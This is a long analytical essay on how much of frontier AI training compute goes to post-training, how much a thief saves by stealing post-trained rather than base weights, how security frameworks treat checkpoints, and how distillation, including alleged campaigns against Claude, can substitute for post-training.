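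To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord uses earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training gives about the same gain as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Achieving that gain, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, would then require a million times as much reinforcement learning. The comparison between training and inference is the weakest step in his argument, because one of the estimates comes from programs that play board games and any error in the ratio grows with each tenfold increase.

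Even so, putting Ord's figures into the formula above gives reinforcement learning a best share of a quarter. By his figures, pretraining gains three times as much as reinforcement learning from each tenfold increase, so *a* is three times *b*. Ord did not make this calculation, and it assumes that the gains from the two stages are separate and can be added together, but the result is close to the one from chess.

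Ord argues that the period when developers could scale up reinforcement learning cheaply is ending. He estimates that reinforcement learning had grown about a millionfold by November 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He says a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase could still bring one or two more jumps in performance. After that, most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

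Ord offers an explanation in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Late in pretraining, each token gives the model perhaps 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade, a whole attempt gives at most 1 bit. An attempt of 10,000 tokens gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For an attempt of a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less. An attempt gives the full 1 bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At the 2% success rate that developers treat as a minimum, it gives about 0.14 bits.

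These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord notes that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment. Graders can also provide more than one bit by awarding partial credit. Ord suspects that the shortage of information will lead models to improve more at the tasks developers train them on than at other tasks.

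Low information alone can't explain the shallow slope. If reinforcement learning were always 30,000 times less efficient, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic chart but be just as steep. The slope becomes shallower only if efficiency falls as training goes on, which longer attempts can cause. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts already made. Compute then grows with the square of the number of attempts, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many attempts, and the slope halves. Better tasks or a limit on length could partly reverse this decline. If reinforcement learning needed only 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain, its best share would be 33% to 40%.

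A different limit appears in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues. As Shen and colleagues describe it, performance follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^γ)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and γ sets the steepness. With γ = 1, increasing compute from M to 10M takes the model from 50% to 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points. A developer that keeps training the same base model in the same way will eventually get almost no improvement from further spending.

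Better pretraining seems to raise the ceiling. Shen and colleagues fitted the S-curve to ten runs of their 20-million-parameter model, the only size they trained for long enough. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. If this also holds for large language models, a developer whose reinforcement learning has stalled would have to improve the base model, which would lower the share again.

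### Running out of compute, tasks or text

Developers can't keep multiplying reinforcement learning compute by ten every few months once it matches the compute used for the rest of training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025, starts from OpenAI's statement that it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, a model from about four months earlier. Total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. When reinforcement learning catches up with that total, its growth has to slow to the same rate.

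This limits growth in reinforcement learning compute but not its share of the total. Suppose a developer splits its compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the total grows fourfold a year. If both stages grow at the same rate, reinforcement learning's share stays at 50%. If pretraining stops growing and reinforcement learning takes all the new compute, its share reaches 88% after one year and 97% after two.

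Pretraining could stop growing because developers run out of text. Vladimir Nesov, replying to Ord's argument, expects natural text to run short at around 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP of pretraining, while reinforcement learning could still use more compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that range is roughly 60 to 180 trillion tokens. A developer that follows Pope's logic would run short of text at a lower level of compute, because training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 150 trillion tokens takes only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

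Nesov also argues that reinforcement learning could take most of the compute even if it scales badly. Some skills hardly appear in natural text, so a model has to learn them by practising. Even if reinforcement learning needed only 5% of the compute for skills that either stage can teach, he suggests, developers might still give it 70% of the total to get the skills that pretraining can't provide. This is the best argument for a share well above the 20% to 40% that comes from comparing slopes, because that comparison rests on the assumption that both stages improve the same abilities. His 5% and 70% are illustrations, though, and nobody has measured how much of a frontier model's value comes from skills that pretraining can't provide.

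Epoch AI warned that developers might not find or write enough suitable tasks for reinforcement learning, and that experiments might add a lasting overhead. Under the earlier assumptions, matching the chip time of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run took about 80 million attempts, or 1 million tasks at Beam's rate of roughly 80 attempts per task. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would need 10 million tasks, which would cost $2 billion to $20 billion at $200 to $2,000 each. Developers can reduce that cost by collecting tasks automatically, reusing old ones or training on longer attempts, but the supply of tasks may come to limit reinforcement learning as much as the supply of chips.

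Companies behind the frontier can avoid much of this spending. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining the original base model for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% as much for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models performed well on benchmarks, partly because their developers had first fine-tuned them on reasoning generated by other companies' models. The share could therefore rise for frontier models while staying very low for others.

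### How the 2025 forecasts have fared

Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026 if its rapid growth continued. As a rough starting point, it used DeepSeek-R1, whose reinforcement learning it estimated at about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, less than a third of that estimate.

The mistake makes little difference to the date when reinforcement learning catches up. If it started at R1's estimated scale in January 2025 and grew tenfold every three to five months, it would have caught up between September 2025 and April 2026 with a frontier that began at 10²⁶ FLOP. Starting at a third of that scale adds two to four months.

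The claims for Grok 4, made two months after the forecast, and for Composer 1.5, made in February 2026, suggest that the forecast came true on time or early for a few companies. But DeepSeek reported a much smaller share for V3.2, and the largest developers, which matter most, have not disclosed theirs, so the forecast remains unverified for them.

There is less evidence on the predicted slowdown in growth. Cursor's twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 is not clearly a counterexample, because it may have started from a low base, where Epoch AI expected large jumps to remain affordable.

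Epoch AI also thought that progress in reasoning models might slow after the catch-up, and Ord's argument suggests the same. No slowdown had appeared by April 2026. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of AI capability, according to its summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

This is evidence against the view that capabilities would stall as soon as reinforcement learning reached pretraining scale. It is weaker evidence against Ord's main claim, because he expected longer reasoning to keep improving results and allowed for another 10-fold or 100-fold increase in training. Testing his claim would require comparing models from before and after reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining, at the same number of reasoning tokens. It would also require knowing how much reinforcement learning each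 model received, which developers do not publish.

### If the stages merge

All of these forecasts assume that pretraining ends before reinforcement learning begins. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) shows that a developer can use one training rule for both. Pretraining, continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning already train the model to make the tokens in its training data more likely. The paper applies the same rule to reinforcement learning by treating the model's own successful attempts as more training data.

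Each successful attempt gets a weight of 1 divided by the success rate on that task, and failed attempts get zero. If two of eight attempts pass, the success rate is 0.25 and each successful attempt counts four times. On average, this gives the same update as a known reinforcement learning method. The generators add new attempts to a common store that also holds ordinary text, and the trainer draws attempts and text in whatever proportions the developer chooses. Conventional training is the special case in which the developer uses only one of the two at a time.

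Song and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter model that learned reasoning puzzles. They mixed worked solutions into the last part of pretraining and later trained on attempts and text together. Mixed training gave the best accuracy for the compute used at the smallest and largest budgets, while separate stages did better in between. On puzzles larger than any in training, mixed training did better at almost every budget. In a second set of experiments, adding curated text to the mathematical training of a 760-million-parameter model helped it keep what it had learned earlier but lowered its coding accuracy.

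The experiments are small, and Song and colleagues have no scaling law that predicts the best mixture. Some of the boundary also remains, because the models still went through ordinary pretraining before they made any attempts, and adapting a finished model to a new task would still need a separate stage. A company like Cursor, which starts from another developer's model, would have a clear boundary whatever method that developer had used.

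For a developer that trained its own model this way, "post-training" could refer to a period or to a kind of data. Suppose that the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier invented example, with its 20 trillion tokens of text and 1 trillion rollout tokens, makes its first attempt after 15 trillion tokens of text. Without a reference model, the FLOP divide as follows:

| What counts as post-training | FLOP | Share |
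|---|---|---|
| Everything after the first attempt | 3.8 × 10²⁴ of 1.28 × 10²⁵ | 30% |
| Only generating and training on attempts | 8 × 10²³ of 1.28 × 10²⁵ | 6% |

The second definition is better for comparisons because the share stays the same when the same work is moved earlier or later. It also works for chip time if the developer records the generators' time separately and divides the trainer's time according to the tokens it processed. Worked solutions and other curated text would still need their own rule, as they already do in mid-training. But a share defined by kind of data no longer describes the difference between two files. The checkpoint from just before the first attempt would lack a quarter of the text training as well as all the reinforcement learning, so the developer would never have a finished base model to compare with the final one.

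## How much stolen post-trained weights save compared with a base model

The amount a thief saves by copying a model's final weights is not the same as the amount the developer spent on them. If post-training made up half of the developer's spending, the final weights are not necessarily worth twice as much to steal as the base model's. Two other amounts are easy to confuse with these.

### Four amounts of money

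These amounts can differ widely, as they do for GPT-4. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives $78 million as the reported amount its developer spent on training.

Repeating the work today would cost much less. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), states that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, matching GPT-4 in October 2026 would take about a fortieth of the compute it took when OpenAI released the model in March 2023. At unchanged chip prices, that compute would cost around $2 million.

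A later developer can also skip many of the original experiments. Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that knowing something is possible helps a competitor focus its work. They reasoned that companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't clearly do so, so nobody knows how much followers save, though they are unlikely to avoid all research costs. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 excluded its earlier research, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware, though the hardware was also used for other work.

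Copying a model's weights doesn't give a thief the customers, reputation or capacity to serve users that the model's earnings depend on. But some of a model's value may never appear as sales. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting frontier models from the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of these models to come increasingly from automating their developers' own research. A rival that used a stolen model this way could gain far more than the training cost.

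A thief's saving depends on the replacement cost, which is what that thief would otherwise have to pay for an equally useful model. For GPT-4 it is now close to zero, because anyone can download a stronger model for free. For a current model it depends heavily on the thief. Cursor says tasks on its own coding benchmark cost an average of $0.44 each with Composer 2.5, so a company that needed a million such tasks done could pay $440,000 and would not need a $100 million training run. A rival developer that wanted to modify the model or sell access to it would need its own weights. An actor that can't obtain enough advanced chips for pretraining may be unable to train a replacement at any price.

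### The simple argument

The argument for a large extra saving has four steps:

1. A model's weights contain the results of all the training that produced them.
2. A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of that training.
3. Post-training accounts for a share *r* of the cost, and pretraining for the rest.
4. If the whole training cost *T*, the post-trained weights therefore save *T*, while the base weights save (1 − *r*)*T*.

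Dividing one saving by the other gives:

saving from post-trained weights ÷ saving from base weights = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

The shares in the table cover roughly the range that developers have disclosed:

| Post-training share | Ratio of savings | Extra saving if the base weights save $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | $2 million |
| 10% | 1.11 | $11 million |
| 50% | 2 | $100 million |
| 85% | 6.7 | $567 million |

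Errors in the share change the ratio much more when the share is high. Raising the share from 2% to 10% increases the ratio by less than a tenth, while raising it from 80% to 90% doubles the ratio from 5 to 10. The high figures also have the least certain definitions. Cursor's 85% for Composer 2.5 includes continued pretraining, and if that made up 20 of the 85 percentage points, the ratio would be 2.9 instead of 6.7.

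RAND calls weights the culmination of the compute, data and algorithmic improvements that go into a model. Reproducing them requires all three, but a thief needs only the chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, parts of which the thief might work out from the weights.

The argument fails at its second step, which is true only if the thief would otherwise have repeated the same training at the same cost. A thief with a cheaper way to get an equally useful model saves only what that way would have cost.

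### Allowing for substitutes

Suppose that a thief already has the base weights and wants a model as useful as the post-trained one. It can repeat the post-training at a cost of *R*, or use the cheapest substitute that works as well, at a cost of *S*. It will choose whichever costs less. Stealing the post-trained weights spares it that payment, so:

extra saving = the smaller of R and S

The substitute might be distillation, which means training on the outputs of another, stronger model, or it might be a different model altogether. If the result is somewhat worse, *S* should include the value the thief loses. The same applies if the thief skips post-training, which costs no money but loses everything it would have added.

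*R* also depends on the thief. It includes human data and whatever experiments the thief would need to get the training to work. A rival developer that can reuse its own RL environments would pay less than a start-up that has to buy them.

In the invented $420 million budget, the developer spent $220 million on pretraining and $200 million on post-training. Each of these totals includes $160 million for experiments and failed runs. The simple argument is based on the full totals.

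Now suppose the thief is a competent rival that would need only a quarter of the experiments. Repeating the pretraining would cost it $60 million plus $40 million, or $100 million. Repeating the post-training would cost $20 million for compute, $20 million for data and $40 million for experiments, or $80 million. Suppose also, for illustration, that a substitute for the post-training costs $15 million and works on any base of similar quality.

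| | Simple argument | Corrected, no cheaper substitute | Corrected, $15 million substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from base weights | $220 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Extra saving | $200 million | $80 million | $15 million |
| Saving from post-trained weights | $420 million | $180 million | $115 million |
| Ratio | 1.91 | 1.80 | 1.15 |

Counting fewer experiments reduces the savings by more than half but barely changes the ratio, because it lowers the cost of both stages by similar proportions. The ratio depends much more on the choice of substitute.

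Once a substitute costs less than repeating the post-training, a rising post-training share increases the thief's extra saving only to the extent that the cheapest substitute also becomes more expensive. If the developer doubled its post-training budget to $400 million, the simple ratio would rise from 1.91 to 2.82, but the extra saving would stay at $15 million unless the additional training also made the model harder to match.

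The ratio can also be misleading when the alternative doesn't require the stolen base. Suppose the $15 million substitute worked just as well on a free public base. A thief would then pay $15 million with or without the stolen base, so stealing the base would save nothing, while stealing the post-trained weights would save $15 million. The ratio would be infinite, even though the theft would save much less than in any column of the table. The extra saving in dollars is a better guide.

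### Four thefts

A thief who steals a closed base model gets the results of pretraining and any mid-training, but still has to turn the base into a usable model. In the invented example, the theft saves $100 million if the thief would otherwise have pretrained a similar model, and nothing if a public base would serve equally well. If the closed base is somewhat better than any public one, the theft saves what the difference is worth to the thief, up to $100 million.

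**The post-trained version of the same model** saves a thief another $15 million to $80 million, for a total of $115 million to $180 million. The thief can use the model immediately and can still train it further. Thomson Reuters, for example, built its Thomson models on ones that Alibaba had already post-trained. A thief who has the post-trained weights will therefore rarely need the base model as well.

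**A post-trained model built on a public base.** A developer can customise an open base model to create a closed product, as the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described in a report on open model weights. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is such a product, built on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. The simple formula gives a ratio of 6.7 here, but a thief saves nothing on the base weights because they are already public. The theft saves only the cost of Cursor's continued pretraining and post-training, or of the cheapest substitute for both. With the invented figures, and ignoring continued pretraining, that would be $15 million to $80 million. Stealing a model with a very high post-training share can therefore save less than stealing one with a low share and an expensive closed base.

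In the same report, NTIA expected the gap between the resources needed for customising a model and for training one from scratch to keep widening. For Composer, however, Cursor says it used several times as much compute to customise the base model as had gone into training that model. NTIA's expectation may still hold for modest changes to a model.

**A checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning** is the hardest case to price. In the equation that Shen and colleagues fitted to their chess models, the score rises by a fixed amount *g* for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A model that has used half of a run's compute is about 0.3*g* short of its final score, because log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3. If the run's gains came over two tenfold increases, from 1% of its compute to 100%, a thief who took the halfway checkpoint would get 85% of them.

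Finishing the run would be poor value for the thief. If all $20 million of final post-training compute in the invented budget went into reinforcement learning, the checkpoint would save the thief half of that. The thief would still have to spend $10 million on the rest of the run, $20 million to replace the tasks and graders, and about $40 million on experiments to get its own training system working. The total would be about $70 million, compared with $80 million for repeating all of post-training. The $15 million substitute would be much cheaper, and using the checkpoint as it is would be cheaper still.

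Midway checkpoints are sometimes used outside the developer's internal systems. Cursor also trains Composer on real user interactions and releases an improved checkpoint several times a day, so while that training continues, customers are using a checkpoint from an unfinished run.

### Cost share is not value share

InstructGPT is the clearest example of why the post-training share can be a poor measure of usefulness. Post-training took about 1.8% of the compute for the 175-billion-parameter version, so the simple formula gives a ratio of 1.02. Yet *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that human judges preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. If both models were pretrained on the same amount of text, pretraining the smaller one took less than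 1% as much compute.

When the models were the same size, the judges preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 percentage points). That fell to 71% (±4 points) when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Anyone could therefore get part of InstructGPT's advantage at almost no cost by writing a better prompt.

These results measure which answers people preferred on the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent. They don't show that the small model contained more knowledge than GPT-3 or could solve harder problems. A thief who wanted a working assistant immediately would have been better off with the small post-trained model, but a thief with the skill to post-train GPT-3 would probably have preferred the larger base model.

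Stealing InstructGPT's post-trained weights instead of the base model would have saved a capable rival little extra money, even though post-training made the model much more useful. Repeating the post-training would have taken under 2% of the total compute and the work of about 40 contractors. The post-trained weights would have been worth much more to a thief that lacked the expertise to do this itself.

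The opposite can happen with very large reinforcement learning runs. Suppose a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, then doubles its reinforcement learning spending. The post-training share rises from 50% to 67% and the simple ratio from 2 to 3, but by the chess equation the score rises by only 0.3*g*. A thief might value that improvement highly if it made the model reliable enough for a new kind of work, but the developer's spending is not evidence that it did.

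How useful the post-training is to a thief also depends on what the thief wants to do. Developers use part of it to make models refuse dangerous requests, and that part has no value to a thief who wants help with such requests.

### What the thief does not get

Stolen weights don't include the RL environments, graders or training data. The thief can use the skills the model learned from them, but to train its next model it would have to build or buy its own tasks, or steal the developer's.

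The weights also leave out most of the developer's know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between having one capable model and having the methods to build more. Weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, but a better training recipe can improve every later model a company makes. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

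In the invented budget, experiments account for $320 million of the $420 million. The competent rival would still have to spend $80 million on experiments. Stolen know-how could save much of that $80 million and some of the cost of experiments for later models, whereas the stolen weights save at most $180 million once. After a few generations, the know-how could be worth more than the weights to a thief with plenty of chips and engineers. A thief without them would find the know-how nearly useless, but could sell it to someone better equipped.

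Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also write that post-training techniques typically improve a model at low cost. That description fits the largest training runs that now use these techniques less well. The central calculation in GRPO fits on one line, but Reflection assigned about 10,500 chips to reinforcement learning for Beam. Someone who steals the weights avoids paying for such a run, which they would still have to do if they had stolen only the recipe.

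Running the model also costs money. Beam's weights take up about a terabyte, so they need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two ordinary servers, with 16 such chips in total, would cost about $280,000 a year at $2 per chip-hour. That is small compared with the savings above, but the servers would support only a limited number of users. A thief who wanted to compete for customers would have to spend much more. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 implied about $2.7 billion for serving customers.

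### How quickly stolen weights lose value

If the compute needed to match a model halves every eight months, a $60 million pretraining run would cost $30 million to match after eight months and $7.5 million after two years. The stolen model falls behind the frontier faster than the cost of matching it drops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year and frontier training compute grows about fivefold. Together these multiply effective compute by about 15 a year, so a year-old frontier model has about a fifteenth of the effective compute of a new one.

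Post-trained models can become outdated while their base is still in use. Within about three months of releasing Composer 1.5, Cursor had released both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which share a base. Cursor reports that further training raised the score from 52.2% to 63.2% on the harder tasks in its own benchmark, and from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, a public test of software engineering in several programming languages. Someone who had stolen Composer 2 would soon have had a model inferior to Cursor's latest. A thief able to do its own post-training could keep improving the stolen model and would probably get more use out of it.

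A stolen model loses commercial value as better models are released, but it keeps all its abilities. If it can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, it remains just as useful for that purpose unless defences improve.

### How security frameworks treat base models and checkpoints

RAND's framework has five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. The right level for a model depends on the risk it poses, and no level is reserved for a particular training stage. The framework also covers unfinished models, since the five settings RAND considered include model training and research such as fine-tuning. RAND also warns that strong security around one copy of the weights does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A developer that guards its released model but leaves late checkpoints on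 a less secure research cluster has the same problem.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because developers often scraped training data from public sources or bought it from commercial suppliers, so they did not fully control it. That reasoning applies better to pretraining text than to RL environments built under an exclusive contract. Later proposals would protect more than the weights. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for AI security. Hardware-based protection for weights, code and data in use ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights ranked eighth. Several contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

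The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also covers research, software and model outputs that could help an adversary build or distil a comparable model. Under the draft, the most sensitive weights would stay in isolated enclaves, each in a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Post-training doesn't change the number of weights, so the limit slows the theft of a base model, a midway checkpoint and a final model equally. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, copying Beam's terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours. The limit would also make it hard to spread reinforcement learning across several sites, because the generators need new weights so often. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that updates could be carried between sites once a day on encrypted drives.

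The attackers considered here might spend up to $1 billion on one operation. That is more than twice the hypothetical training budget, so saving money can't be the main motive for a theft on that scale. A state might pay that much to get the model sooner, to obtain something it could not build, or to learn what a rival can do. The extra saving from stealing post-trained weights matters more to commercial thieves and less well-funded groups.

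Thiergart and colleagues let each developer set the capability thresholds that determine which models need this protection. Capability also matters in Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the code commit to protecting their models throughout the life cycle, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. This exemption fits the idea of replacement cost, since stealing a model saves little when a better one is free.

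Capability tests can understate the value of a base model. A base model may do worse than a public model that has already been post-trained, yet become much better after another $15 million of post-training. A developer that tested only the base model might protect it too lightly, even though it accounts for $100 million of the $115 million that a thief would save by taking the final weights. A more useful test would measure what the base model can do after as much post-training as a likely thief could afford. During reinforcement learning, the developer would also need to raise its security before the model crosses a capability threshold, because a checkpoint copied the day before could be almost as capable.

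## Whether a thief could get the post-training more cheaply another way

The invented budget assumed a $15 million substitute for the post-training, which cut the extra saving from $80 million to $15 million. The most likely real substitute is distillation. If a thief with a stolen base model can copy the post-training by sending questions to the finished product, the post-trained weights are worth little more than the base weights.

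### Two ways to copy a model

In the simpler method, the copier sends many prompts to the stronger model, called the teacher, and fine-tunes its own model, the student, to reproduce the written replies. This is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a model. Each example provides a training signal at every token, rather than just once per attempt.

The main weakness of this method, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), is that the student learns only from situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no examples of how to recover, and further mistakes follow. The problem gets worse as the text gets longer.

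On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempt and the teacher score it. For each token in the attempt:

penalty = log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is the natural logarithm of their ratio, about 3.9, and it would be zero if both gave it 50%. Training lowers the average penalty, so the student becomes more like the teacher in the situations the student reaches. The teacher only has to process the attempt, which costs much less than generating one.

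The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models compared this method with reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Training | AIME 2024 score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on written answers | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

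The 1,800 GPU-hours don't include training the teacher model. Someone copying the model doesn't pay for that either, so the tenfold saving is the right figure for this question.

In an experiment closer to the thief's position, Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter base model on mathematics, then distilled the result back into the original base. Distillation reached the same score in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Each step also used less compute, so distillation needed 50 to 100 times less compute in total. In another test, the student came close to its teacher after 5,120 attempts at a single problem, which suggests that a copier may not need to buy many tasks.

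Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies that work, and teaching a strategy takes much less compute than finding one. The lab considers pretraining very difficult to distil. If that is right, post-training is the easier part of a model to copy, however much the developer spent on it. But these experiments were tiny, and the Qwen3 reinforcement learning run cost only about $36,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

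### What an outsider can't see

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for each token the student writes. Anyone can calculate these probabilities for an open-weight model like Qwen3. A closed commercial service usually returns only text, and even one that gives probabilities for its own output may not score text supplied by the customer. An outsider is therefore mostly limited to distilling a closed model from its written answers, which is the weaker of the two methods.

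Closed services also often hide much of the reasoning, so a student model is trained on the final answer to a hard problem without the thousands of tokens of work that led to it. The copier can ask the teacher model to explain an answer afterwards, but the explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

Someone who has stolen the post-trained weights faces neither restriction. They can read all the reasoning and calculate the probability of any token in any text. They can also use the stolen model as an on-policy teacher for other models, including future ones, with no supplier to detect them and close their accounts. This makes post-trained weights more valuable to a thief who trains their own models.

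Distillation on written answers worked well in 2025 when the reasoning was visible. Two older Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, scored 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024 after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers to 800,000 prompts, which included its reasoning. Further gains took many more prompts, however. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 prompts, and it scored 60%. The company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million. A competition problem also needs only one long response, so these results provide little evidence about tasks in which a model takes hundreds of actions.

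### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the developers reached the models through resellers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it targeted |
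|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers against rubrics, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model the campaign was meant to improve. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

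Some of the alleged methods got around the restrictions on outsiders. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. In other prompts, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, so that Claude served as a reward model for DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that copiers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of training tasks. Buying 20,000 tasks from a vendor at the usual $200 to $2,000 each would cost $4 million to $40 million, so distillation could replace human data as well as compute.

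In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). A September report attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic claims that Moonshot sent its customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as its own and used Claude's reasoning transcripts as training data.

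Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and DeepSeek did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally answered the February accusations either, according to *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* on iTiger, an investor news feed. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. CSET, a research centre, translated an earlier ministry statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, and notes in its introduction that the ministry denied the copying while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

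*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He called the accusation against Alibaba an attempt to hold back China's technology. Anthropic's September report later accused SenseTime of training on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

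Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to present the copying as important. Its evidence concerns the number of exchanges, and it has not published a measurement of how much they improved any model. Such evidence was also lacking in July, when the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot, which had just released Kimi K3, had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited Moonshot's own technical work.

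The cost of such a campaign is easier to estimate. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 20,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, they would cost about $1.8 million at Grok 4's launch prices. Exchanges ten times as long would cost $18 million. The copier would also have to pay for filtering and training, but $15 million is a reasonable guess for the cost of a working substitute, though how well it would work remains an open question.

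### Why long tasks are harder to copy

No public study seems to have measured how far distilled models fall short of their teachers on long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. The main argument for a lasting gap is that errors build up across those steps.

Suppose a teacher makes a fatal mistake on 0.2% of its turns and a distilled student on 1%. The teacher would complete a 13-turn task without a fatal mistake 97% of the time, and the student 88% of the time. On a 249-turn task, the figures are 61% and 8%. Real models can recover from many mistakes, but a student trained on a teacher's written answers learns least about how to recover. On-policy distillation should help, although *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about a later research paper, describes the usual token-by-token version as brittle over long tasks, a problem for which the paper proposes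 a fix.

Long tasks also use up exchanges quickly. Microsoft AI reported that in one of its reinforcement learning runs, a typical attempt took 13 turns on tool-use tasks and 249 on software engineering tasks. If Anthropic counted every turn as one exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover 1 million tool-use attempts but only about 52,000 software engineering attempts. By comparison, Reflection made more than 80 million attempts in its main jobs for Beam.

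Nathan Lambert, who now heads Trillium Labs, included Microsoft's figures in a November 2026 talk at Cornell University. In the slides, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it needs. He compares this to pretraining at the start of 2023 and thinks enough funding and commitment could solve the problem.

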